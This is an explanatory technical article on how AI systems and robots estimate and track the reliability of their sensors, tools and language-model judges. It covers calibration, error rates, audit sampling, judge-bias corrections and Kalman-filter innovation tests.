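# How an AI system estimates and keeps current the reliability of its sensors and tools

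## What a reliability estimate contains and why it goes out of date

An AI system acts on information from instruments and services that it does not fully control. A delivery robot depends on its cameras, wheel encoders and satellite receiver. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls other software to carry them out, depends on web search, code execution, databases and often other models. Each of these is a source. Every source is wrong at some rate or by some amount, and a system with a fair idea of that error can allow for it by giving a noisy sensor less weight, checking a doubtful answer, or dropping a tool. Engineers faced this problem with physical instruments long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from metrology, the science of measurement.

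A reliability estimate is the system's current figure for how often, or by how much, a source is wrong on a given kind of input, together with the uncertainty of that figure. To obtain one, the system must score the source against a more trusted reference, such as a measurement standard, a label that a person has verified, or what happened later.

### Bias, random error and two kinds of calibration

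Suppose a thermometer in a bath at exactly 20.0 °C gives readings of 20.6, 20.4, 20.5 and 20.5. The readings average half a degree too high, which is the bias, and they scatter by about a tenth of a degree. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably, and the two add up to the total error. Averaging n independent readings reduces the scatter by a factor of √n but leaves the bias unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 °C from each reading removes the bias, though the readings still scatter as much as before. Detecting the bias requires a reference, because close agreement among the readings doesn't show whether the bath is at 20 °C or 25 °C.

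Calibration reveals an instrument's bias by comparing its indications with a standard. JCGM defines it as a two-step process. The first step establishes, under specified conditions, how the instrument's indications relate to the standard's values, with uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to turn later indications into results. Phillips, Estler and colleagues, in a technical account of the calibration process, emphasize the conditions under which its results are valid. For example, a correction found for a thermometer in a stirred bath may be wrong when the same thermometer is on a warm motor housing.

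Machine-learning researchers use the word calibration differently. A source has good probability calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A common score is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports this error for thirteen tools that check whether a bibliographic reference is genuine, and treats a value below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the genuine references, close to the lowest rate in the group, yet its calibration error was 0.297. A system could rely on it to leave genuine references alone and still have little use for its stated confidence.

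### Errors in yes-or-no answers

Many sources return a binary verdict, such as fault or no fault, genuine or fabricated, or valid or invalid. A false alarm is a sound item that the detector flags, and a miss is a faulty item that it passes. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that it flags. A confusion matrix gives the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and sound items correctly passed. The two error rates have different denominators because false alarms can occur only among sound items and misses only among faulty ones.

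*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews how systems can adjust their reliance on language models. Its running example comes from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a textbook planning problem in which a robot must restack blocks into a goal arrangement, one block at a time. GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 random problems. The reference was VAL, a symbolic validator that checks each plan step by step against the rules and the goal. GPT-4's first plans were valid on 40 of the 100 problems, so its estimated valid-plan rate is 0.40. The estimate should also include a standard 95% interval, which runs from about 31% to 50% with only 100 trials.

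In another arrangement GPT-4 also acted as the checker. It judged its own plans and sent them back for revision until it approved one or the limit of fifteen rounds ran out. VAL then scored its verdicts on the 100 final plans:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid plans | 38 | 7 | 45 |

The checker was right about 61 of 100 plans, but that figure is close to useless because approving every plan unread would score 55. The two error rates are far more informative. The checker accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones (2%). If an invalid plan is the fault to be caught, these are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Valmeekam and colleagues call the 38 wrong approvals false positives because they treat a valid plan as the positive class. Since papers differ in which class they call positive, it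 is safer to state what the tool wrongly accepted and what it wrongly rejected.

The two rates also decide whether checking is worth its cost. As Samani and Atkeson work it out, running this checker over the 100 plans prevents seven invalid executions, at the price of 100 checks and one valid plan thrown away. Write c for the cost of one check, L for the loss when the robot executes an invalid plan, and w for the loss when it discards a valid one. If rejecting an invalid plan costs nothing further, checking pays when

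7L > 100c + w.

When w is small, the checker is worth using only if a bad execution is more than about 14 times as bad as running a check. A faultless checker would catch all 45 invalid plans, so it would be worth using once a bad execution was a little over twice as bad as a check. A checker with the opposite errors, accepting 1 invalid plan and rejecting 38 valid ones, would also be 61% accurate, but it would be worth using only if 44L > 100c + 38w. It would suit a robot that a bad plan would wreck, but would be a poor choice where valid plans are scarce.

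These 2023 results come from a model several generations old. They illustrate the definitions but don't show what current models can plan or check. The checker's false-acceptance rate on fresh plans may also well have been lower than 84%, because the 100 plans came from a loop that stopped as soon as the checker approved, so plans it was inclined to accept are over-represented.

### One source, several reliabilities

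A follow-up paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), bears this out. On a different set of Blocksworld plans, many of them deliberately constructed, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and wrongly rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). In Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with the names of actions and objects disguised, it rejected nearly every plan. It accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. Its overall accuracy still rose from 72% to 80%, because about four in five of the plans in that test were invalid.

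Even within plain Blocksworld, the checker's reliability depended on the kind of plan. It rejected all 100 plans that Stechly and colleagues had generated at random, but only 25 of the 40 inexecutable plans that GPT-4 itself had written. An engineer who had tested it only on random plans would have recorded a perfect score and overestimated its reliability on the plans it would check in use.

A reliability estimate also depends on which property the reference tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers in the training of language models, gives the example of a correct final answer reached through flawed steps. A verifier that accepts it makes no error if the property is a correct answer, but makes a false acceptance if the property is valid reasoning. The same is true of the citation checkers. Nobody has settled whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue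 counts as a hallucinated citation, and when Kim and colleagues rescored such cases, a different tool ranked first.

Samani and Atkeson turn this into a general procedure in which the quantity to estimate follows from the source's role, the form of its output, and the property that matters. They write about language models, but several of their cases apply equally to sensors and ordinary software.

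| What the source supplies | What to estimate | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Share of plans that are valid | Run each original plan through a validator |
| A verdict | False-acceptance and false-rejection rates | Pair each verdict with a reference label |
| A score or ranking | Rank agreement or correlation with human ratings | Compare both on the same items |
| An estimate of a physical quantity | Bias, repeatability, uncertainty | Repeat the estimate and compare it with a reference measurement |
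| A prediction of how a process will behave | Error one step and several steps ahead | Compare with new observations, at the horizon of actual use |
| A probability forecast | Calibration, and how concentrated and accurate the forecasts are | Record each forecast before its outcome arrives |
| A choice of which tool or model to use | Share of inputs sent to a contributor with the best result | Run every contributor on the same test inputs |
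| A control command | Probability of a defined failure per command | Record the command before any safety filter alters it |

Several rows are for the original output, before other components have acted on it. When GPT-4 revised its plans using VAL's feedback, 88 of 100 ended up valid. That figure measures the planner and validator working in a loop, so a system that recorded it as GPT-4's own reliability would overrate the planner by a factor of more than two. Samani and Atkeson warn that an average can also mislead when a source's errors are rare but very large.

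The reference also has limits. A validator checks only the property it encodes, a simulator can serve as a reference only after someone has measured its error against real outcomes, and a physical measurement may be late, noisy or a proxy for the quantity of interest. A second language model is easy to query, but it may share the first one's errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes the general pattern as a trade-off between availability and credibility, in which the judgments available in large numbers are seldom the most trustworthy.

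### Failures that leave no trace in the log

A system can count loud failures without extra checks because they produce an error message or a timeout. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an experiment on tool-using agents, Kraishan (2026) produced three kinds of loud failure: a call that times out, a tool that is no longer in the registry, and a call that fails because a parameter seems to have a new name. In a fourth, silent fault, the call succeeded and returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one element missing.

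*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) draws the line slightly differently, by whether the response reports that the call failed. Null, empty and truncated results that arrive with a success status therefore count as silent failures. A simple format check catches many of these, but only a reference or some independent expectation will catch a plausible wrong number. An error rate taken from a tool's error log therefore measures how often the tool answers, not how often the answer is right.

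### What a stale estimate costs

Take a detector that watches for a fault present in 2% of cases. It flags 95% of the faulty cases and 1% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(fault | alarm) = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

In 10,000 cases, the detector flags 190 of the 200 faults and 98 of the 9,800 sound cases, so an alarm is real with probability 190/288, or 66%. If the false-alarm rate drifts to 10% unnoticed, the detector still flags 190 faults but also flags 980 sound cases. The probability that an alarm is real falls to 190/1,170, or 16%, while a system using the old figure still puts it at 66%. If each alarm stops a production line or causes a sensor's data to be discarded, most of those interventions are now mistakes. The absence of an alarm means almost the same as before, since about one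 in a thousand cases without an alarm has a fault at either false-alarm rate.

The 66% can become wrong even if the detector doesn't change. If faults become rarer and occur in 0.5% of cases, the chance that an alarm is real drops to 32%, even though both error rates stay the same. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of use and those behind the estimate, and it is common when a figure comes from a test set with many faults. Among the citation checkers, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the fabricated references and flagged 41% of the genuine ones. On the benchmark, where more than half of the entries are fabricated, about 70% of its flags were right. If 2% of entries were fabricated, 4% of its flags would be right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar comparison for detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, an ensemble with 9.4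 times the false-alarm rate of a single detector had a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector.

Sources also change. JCGM, in *4.21 instrumental drift*, uses that term only for a change in an instrument's indications that comes from the instrument's own properties and not from the quantity it measures. For tools and models, drift can mean any change in behaviour or error rate over time, gradual or sudden. In hosted language models it is often sudden and unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The monitoring had no ground truth, so it counted likely changes, not confirmed ones. Pinning a model's version does not fully protect against drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias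 in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, under a pinned version, one measured component of the model's bias halved between June and August while another stayed exactly the same, a shift that a single summary score could have hidden.

An estimate should therefore include the figure, its uncertainty, its date, the version of the source, the kind of input, the property and the reference. Even then, it may come from the wrong inputs. Samani and Atkeson mention BORA, an optimisation program that queries a language model for suggestions only when its own search stalls, so all its evidence about the model comes from stalled searches. They also describe a group of agents that moved to a new 3D printer and received different documentation at the same time, which made it hard to attribute any change in performance to one or the other.

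To keep an estimate current, the system repeats a cycle of collecting evidence, testing the estimate and revising it. The first estimate comes from a calibration certificate, from tests before deployment, or from a cautious guess with wide uncertainty. In use, the system scores some of the source's outputs against a reference, and it has to continue even when the source seems reliable, or it will miss a decline. It then tests whether the new evidence differs from the old estimate by more than chance would explain. If so, it revises the figure, its uncertainty, or both, and goes on collecting evidence. For the detector with the drifting false-alarm rate, following up twenty randomly chosen alarms would probably be enough to reveal the change, because about three would be real faults, compared with the thirteen or so expected under the old estimate.

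## Checking a source against known answers

When a trusted reference is available, a system can start estimating a source's error rate by counting its wrong answers. If the system compares 200 of a tool's answers with the reference and finds 3 wrong, the observed error rate is 1.5%. Another 200 calls might easily contain one error or six, so the system needs a range for the error rate as well as a single estimate.

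### Counting errors

A common way to get the range is to describe the unknown error rate with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters work like tallies of errors and correct answers. Beta(1, 1) treats every error rate as equally likely, so it is a usual starting point, or prior, for an unfamiliar source. Each error then adds 1 to the first parameter, and each correct answer adds 1 to the second. Three errors and 197 correct answers give Beta(4, 198), which has a mean of 4/202, or 2.0%, and a central 95% interval from 0.5% to 4.3%.

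A system with earlier evidence can start from larger tallies. If tests before deployment found 10 errors in 100 calls, adding them at full weight gives Beta(14, 288), with a mean of 4.6%. An engineer who knows that the tests used unusually hard inputs might give them a tenth of that weight, counting them as 1 error and 9 correct answers, which lowers the mean to 2.4%. The formula doesn't determine this weight, which is a judgement about how closely the tests resemble the calls in use.

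Finding no errors doesn't justify estimating the error rate as zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 answers would all be correct with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean checks rule out only rates above roughly 1% at the 95% level. A tool that answers 10,000 calls a day could pass all 300 checks and still give a hundred wrong answers daily. For n clean checks the limit is about 3/n, so a claim of less than one error per thousand calls needs about 3,000 clean checks.

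These calculations assume that the calls are independent and have the same error rate. Asking ten questions thirty times each may provide little more evidence than asking each one once, because a tool that gets a question right once will probably get it right again.

### Outputs that nobody checks

The checked calls also have to be representative of the unchecked ones, and in a running system they seldom are. As Samani and Atkeson point out, a system observes outcomes only for the contributions it uses or checks. It can therefore miss an improvement as well as a decline. If the system stops calling a tool with a poor record, the record stays poor even after the vendor repairs the tool.

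Checking suspicious outputs more often than others also distorts the estimate. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 calls, of which 100 look doubtful. The system checks all 100 and finds 20 errors, then checks a random 45 of the other 900 and finds 1. The error rate among the checked calls is 21 in 145, or 14.5%, which is too high because doubtful calls make up more than two-thirds of the checks but only a tenth of the traffic. To correct for this, the system weights each checked call by the inverse of its probability of selection. A doubtful call was certain to be checked, so it counts once. Each of the others had a 45/900, or 1 in 20, chance of being checked, so it counts 20 times. The weighted total is 20 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 40 errors in 1,000 calls, or 4%.

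The 4% estimate is less certain than 145 checks would suggest, because half of it comes from a single error. The estimate would have been 6% with two errors among the 45 ordinary calls checked, and 2% with none. The Beta calculation for 1 error in 45 gives a range of 0.5% to 11.5% for the ordinary calls, and so about 2.5% to 12% for all 1,000 calls. More checks should therefore go to the ordinary calls.

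The method depends on the random 45, which are an audit sample. Every call must have some chance of selection, and the system must record that chance. If the system checks an answer only when it looks odd, it never checks plausible wrong answers. It therefore misses the silent failures, and weighting can't correct for them. Samani and Atkeson also recommend sending a known, randomly selected fraction of inputs to each alternative source, so that the system's figures for those sources stay current.

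### A reference that is sometimes wrong

Verified answers are expensive, and many developers use a language-model judge, a model that marks other systems' outputs as right or wrong. Suppose the judge flags 12% of a tool's outputs as wrong. Earlier comparison with human labels showed a hit rate, or sensitivity, of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is the same as a specificity of 95%. If the true error rate is θ, then

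flag rate = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ).

Setting the flag rate to 0.12 gives θ = (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a general form for failure rates:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

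The judge has to be better than guessing for the denominator to be positive, and in practice it has to be much better. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the denominator is Youden's J, a standard summary of test quality, and the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For the Blocksworld checker, J is only 0.14, so the correction would multiply any error in its flag rate by about seven.

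A decent judge can also give a poor estimate if its error rates come from few labels. For the judge that catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct outputs, the false-alarm rate matters most because it applies to the large majority of outputs. If that rate were 2% instead of 5%, the same 12% flag rate would imply that 12.8% of outputs are wrong, compared with 2.9% if it were 10%. Five false alarms among 100 verified correct outputs are compatible with either rate.

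*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used even fewer labels to correct a judge's estimates of how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. On data from Amazon, the correction gave usable rates of 44% to 65%. On MovieLens, a film data set, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Correcting an average also doesn't correct the individual verdicts. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancel in the overall rate, but a system that acts on individual verdicts is still exposed to all 24 errors. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which probably biased their labels towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

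The formula scales up the rate of flags, so it cannot correct for missed defects when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a production system of transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch, it raised no flags and the correction returned zero or less, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For batches with some flags, the study estimates that the true defect rate was three to six times the reported rate. It treats this as an order of magnitude only, because nobody had measured the judge's specificity and because the sensitivity referred to defect patterns while the flags referred to single conversation turns.

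With enough labels, the correction works much as intended. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers' comments on scientific papers, which a judge had classified as similar or not. The judge had agreed with the reference on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the study recomputed the corrected rate 10,000 times, resampling the papers and redrawing the judge's two error rates each time. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from both the small calibration set and the larger set of pairs. The method still assumes that the judge is equally accurate across all the pairs.

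Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that calculates the interval without resampling. They add one success and one failure to the counts behind each of the judge's rates, as a Beta(1, 1) prior does, because this makes intervals from small samples more trustworthy. They tested the formula on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. Across six models, the 95% intervals for a model's win rate contained the true value in 95% to 99% of repeated trials. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

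Someone who has human labels could also skip the judge and count the errors in the labelled outputs. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming an unlimited supply of its verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, their condition implies that it must be correct at least 85% of the time for a source that is wrong half the time, and about 96% of the time for a source that is wrong 5% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Better judges will presumably meet it on more tasks, but it is hardest to meet for a tool that is seldom wrong.

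### A few verified labels and many judgements

The comparison changes if the system uses the verified labels twice, once as direct evidence about the source and once to correct the judge. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge marks every output, a reference also marks a random few, and the average disagreement on those few corrects the judge's overall rate:

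estimate = judge's flag rate on the unverified outputs − (judge's flag rate − true error rate on the verified outputs).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 unverified outputs. A person checks another 200 outputs, chosen at random, and finds 22 errors, while the judge flags 28 of the same 200. The person's labels alone give an error rate of 11%. The judge overstated the rate by 3 points on the verified sample, so the combined estimate is 12% − 3%, or 9%. This is lower than 11% because the judge flagged 14% of the verified outputs but only 12% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more errors than usual.

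A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge affects the estimate. It starts from the estimate based on the labels and adds the difference in flag rates multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 1 the result is the 9% above, and with λ = 0 the system ignores the judge. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the best λ here is about 0.59, and the estimate becomes 11% + 0.59 × (12% − 14%), or 9.8%. Because λ can fall to zero, a weak judge does not make the estimate worse than using the labels alone in large samples.

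Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each method and proved that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. Putting this judge into their formulas, with a true error rate of 9.3%, 200 verified outputs and 10,000 unverified ones, gives the following margins:

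| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.5 |
| Verified labels alone | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.0 |

The judge's verdicts are as useful as about 160 extra human labels if the system combines them well, but using them with the older correction is worse than ignoring them.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 human votes. A random 10% of these served as verified labels, and the researchers repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from uncorrected judge scores nearly always contained the true win rate where the judge's errors happened to cancel, but never did in several other cases. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of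 the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Plain prediction-powered inference needed widths of 0.35 to 0.44, and Rogan-Gladen needed 0.76 to 0.96, which covers most of the possible range.

This is good evidence for correcting a judge, but it gives rather poor support for using one on this task. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. Both judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 such votes, so the researchers trained a classifier to pick out comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with them. Votes on which answer is nicer are also a noisy reference. A judge that checks whether a tool returned the right postcode should do better.

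Chen and Lee disagree about which method to prefer, and the choice depends on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the verified outputs are a random sample of the current ones. Suppose the 200 labels date from a time when the tool was wrong on 9.3% of calls, and it is now wrong on 20%. The judge's flag rate also rises to 20%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.20, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 2.7 points by which the judge overstated the old error rate, and gives 17.3%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference had this kind of bias whenever the share of correct answers differed between the two sets, while Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. Rogan-Gladen keeps that advantage only if the judge's own error rates stay the same, and the Blocksworld results show how much those rates can vary with the kind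 of output.

A system that keeps drawing an audit sample from its current calls avoids the problem and can use PPI++. A system with only a fixed set of old labels is safer using Rogan-Gladen with a wide interval. If the sample includes every doubtful call, as in the 1,000-call example, the correction also needs inverse-probability weights. Chen and colleagues give a version with these weights, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) mentions extensions for systems that choose what to label next based on earlier results.

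### Reference standards and recalibration intervals

The reference for a physical instrument is usually a more accurate instrument. A factory compares its thermometer with a working standard, a laboratory has compared that standard with a more accurate one, and the chain of comparisons continues to a national or international standard. A result with such a chain is called traceable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2019), requires the chain to be unbroken and every step documented, because one missing comparison leaves the error of everything below it unknown.

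Each calibration describes the instrument on one date. NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) explains that measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use, and that only repeated calibration keeps the error bounded. ILAC-G24 / OIML D 10, from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), is the main international guidance on how often to recalibrate. Laboratories choose the first interval based on the manufacturer's advice, the expected wear, the environment, the accuracy they need and data on similar instruments, then adjust it based on later calibration results.

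The simplest way to adjust a calibration interval is the staircase method. In ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), the laboratory lengthens the interval if the instrument's error is within, for example, 80% of the maximum permissible error, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. For a thermometer with a limit of 0.5 °C, an error of 0.3 °C would lengthen the interval and an error of 0.6 °C would shorten it. The current edition, available in Spanish as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), is stricter. Each laboratory chooses the percentage, and any error outside it shortens the interval. With the threshold at 80%, an error of 0.45 °C would now shorten the interval, although the thermometer is still within its limit. Both editions warn against extending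 intervals too far, because when an instrument fails a calibration, every result since its previous calibration is in doubt.

A laboratory can use more of the calibration record by keeping a control chart, on which it plots successive results against time to separate steady drift from scatter. If a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.02 °C a month with scatter of up to 0.1 °C, it could reach the 0.5 °C limit after (0.5 − 0.1)/0.02 = 20 months, so calibrating it every year is safe but every two years is too seldom. For instruments that wear out through use, such as thermocouples at extreme temperatures, the laboratory can count hours in service instead of months.

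ILAC and OIML also describe a "black box", a portable device that checks a few of an instrument's critical parameters every day or more often. The instrument goes for full calibration only if it fails a check. In their 2022 comparison of methods, ILAC and OIML rate this one high for reliability and low for effort. However, the instrument may fail on a parameter the box doesn't measure, and the box itself can drift. For software, the nearest equivalent is a set of probes with known answers, which can also show whether a tool is still the same tool.

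ILAC and OIML advise against fixed calibration intervals that nobody reviews, unless a standard prescribes them, and recommend calibrating new equipment more often. In its laboratory templates, NIST (2019) allows early recalibration when there is evidence of a change, but it also requires a maximum interval in years and rejects the phrase "calibration as needed". The same combination would suit an agent's tools. A system could audit fewer calls after several rounds without errors, but the audit rate should have a minimum because a hosted model can change overnight, whereas a thermometer drifts over months.

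### Late outcomes and the cost of checking

Some references arrive long after the output. A system can't score a delivery forecast, for example, until the parcel comes. Delay also distorts the estimated error rate if errors and successes are discovered at different speeds. Suppose a tool is wrong on 4% of 1,000 calls, customers report half of the errors within a week, and the system can confirm a correct answer only after a month. At the end of the week, the system knows of 20 errors and no successes. Counting only the confirmed cases gives an error rate of 100%, and counting every unreported call as a success gives 2%. The safe course is to score only calls that are at least a month old. That estimate is a month out of date, so a faster, less accurate reference may be worth using alongside it.

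The uncertainty of an error rate also matters when a system decides whether to check every output before use. A faultless check is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds a break-even value, which is the burden of a check divided by the harm from an error. For the tool with 3 errors in 200 calls, the plausible range was 0.5% to 4.3%. If the harm is 500 times the burden, the break-even rate is 0.2%, which is below the range, so the system should check everything. If the harm is 12 times the burden, the break-even rate is about 8%, which is above the range, so checking every call is a waste. If the harm is 50 times the burden, the break-even rate is 2%, near the middle of the range. Further audit checks are most valuable in this case because they could change the decision.

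A system can reduce the work of checking by verifying only some outputs. Samani and Atkeson describe a Sudoku experiment by Kiyani and colleagues in which a language model evaluated proposed moves and a stronger verifier supplied feedback. A program used the feedback to adjust its thresholds for calling the verifier, and it stayed almost as accurate as one that verified every move. Selective checking still needs a random audit sample alongside it, and that sample must be large to give a precise estimate. Estimating a 4% error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 370 random checks, and estimating it to within 1 point takes nearly 1,500.

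## Comparing a sensor's readings with what a model predicts

A moving robot can rarely check a reading against a verified answer, but it can predict the reading from roughly where it was a moment ago and how far its wheels have turned since. Both the prediction and the reading are uncertain, so one gap between them proves little, but a long record of gaps shows whether the sensor is as accurate as the robot's designers assumed. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps an estimate and its variance, and updates both with each new reading.

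### The filter in one dimension

Suppose a delivery robot is in a long corridor. Its wheel encoders measure how far it moves, and a radio beacon measures its distance from one end. The filter estimates that the robot is at 10 m, with a variance of 0.5 m². The encoders then measure 2 m of forward travel, so the filter predicts a position of 12 m. It adds 0.5 m² of variance because wheels slip, which gives the prediction a variance of P = 1 m².

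The beacon now reads 15 m. Its assumed noise variance is R = 1 m². The filter combines the two:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P/(P + R).

K is the Kalman gain, the weight given to the sensor's reading. Here it is 0.5, so the new estimate is 13.5 m. The new variance is (1 − K)P = 0.5 m², lower than the variance of either the prediction or the reading. The next movement raises the variance back to 1 m², so the gain stays at 0.5 from cycle to cycle.

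The variance calculation never uses the readings. If the beacon becomes ten times noisier, the filter still gives it half the weight and reports a variance of 0.5 m². The system must test the readings separately to detect the change.

### Testing the innovations

The difference between the reading and the prediction is the innovation, here 3 m. If the model and both variances are right, innovations average zero and have a variance of S = P + R = 2 m². Dividing the squared innovation by S gives the normalized innovation squared, 9/2 = 4.5. If the errors are normally distributed, this value follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The reading is over that 95% limit, though a healthy beacon would produce a value at least this high about once in 30 readings.

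For a sensor that returns several values at once, S becomes a matrix and the formula becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of innovations. The number of degrees of freedom equals the number of values in each reading, so for a two-dimensional position the average is 2 and the 95% limit is 5.99.

A limit that healthy readings exceed 5% of the time is too low for a fast sensor. The inertial sensors on a quadrotor can deliver 1,000 readings a second, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), so this limit would cause about 50 false alarms every second. Averaging readings makes a fault easier to detect at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The mean of 20 normalized squared innovations from a healthy one-dimensional sensor exceeds 1.57 only 5% of the time. If the beacon's squared innovations average 9 instead of 2, a single reading passes the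 3.84 limit about 36% of the time, while the mean of 20 passes 1.57 almost every time. Averaging can delay detection by up to 20 readings, and general change detectors handle this trade-off more efficiently.

### Re-estimating the noise

After measuring an average squared innovation of 9, the system can revise R. Since S = P + R, the simplest revision is R = 9 − 1 = 8. The beacon's weight falls from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 8) = 0.11, and an innovation of 3 m now moves the estimate by 0.33 m instead of 1.5 m. Over the following cycles the weight rises to about 0.22, because predictions become less certain when they rely less on the beacon.

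In this method, called covariance matching, the system averages the squared innovations over a recent window and adjusts its estimate of the noise variance until S matches that average. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (Lee, Ahmed and Russell, 2026) places it in a family of adaptive methods studied since the 1970s. With a short window, the estimate responds quickly but is rough. Even with a healthy beacon, about one in nine ten-reading windows would average below 1 and imply a negative noise variance, so the system needs a minimum value for the estimate. With 200 readings, the average is typically off by about 10%, but a sudden fault takes far longer to show fully.

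The figure of 8 is only a first approximation because it assumes that P = 1. The filter has been giving half the weight to a beacon much noisier than assumed, so its predictions are worse than it calculates. If the assumed wheel slip is right, an average squared innovation of 9 corresponds to a noise variance of 6.25 and a prediction variance of 2.75. Repeating the revision with the new weight gives a noise variance of about 6.0, and further repetitions settle near 6.25.

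A harder problem is that the wheels may be the source of the error. Suppose the beacon is as accurate as before, but the robot has rolled onto a wet floor, where slipping adds 5.75 m² of variance per step instead of 0.5. Squared innovations would again average 9, but the beacon's weight should now rise to 0.87. A system that attributes the error to the beacon would lower that weight instead.

The correlation between successive innovations can help separate these cases. In a correctly tuned filter, it is zero. If the beacon is noisy and its weight is too high, a reading that is too long moves the estimate too far forward, and the next innovation tends to be negative. The correlation in the example is then about −0.19. If the wheels are slipping, each update corrects only half of the error, the rest appears in the next innovation, and the correlation is about +0.39. Mehra's 1970 paper, *On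 the Identification of Variances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, used such correlations to estimate both sensor and process noise.

The method has limits that more data can't remove. Mehra's approach assumes known dynamics, and the number of unknown entries it can estimate in the process noise matrix is at most the number of state variables times the number of measurements. For a drone with three position and three velocity variables and sensors that measure only position, that limit is 18, while an unrestricted noise matrix has 21 unknowns. Lee, Ahmed and Russell prove that such a matrix can't be recovered from position readings in a constant-velocity model, because different combinations of noise produce identical measurement statistics. They also compared two filters that use a neural network to adapt the process noise. On recorded drone flights, the filter restricted to physically plausible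 combinations reported variances close to its actual errors, while the more flexible one underestimated its errors.

### Bias, and which sensor is at fault

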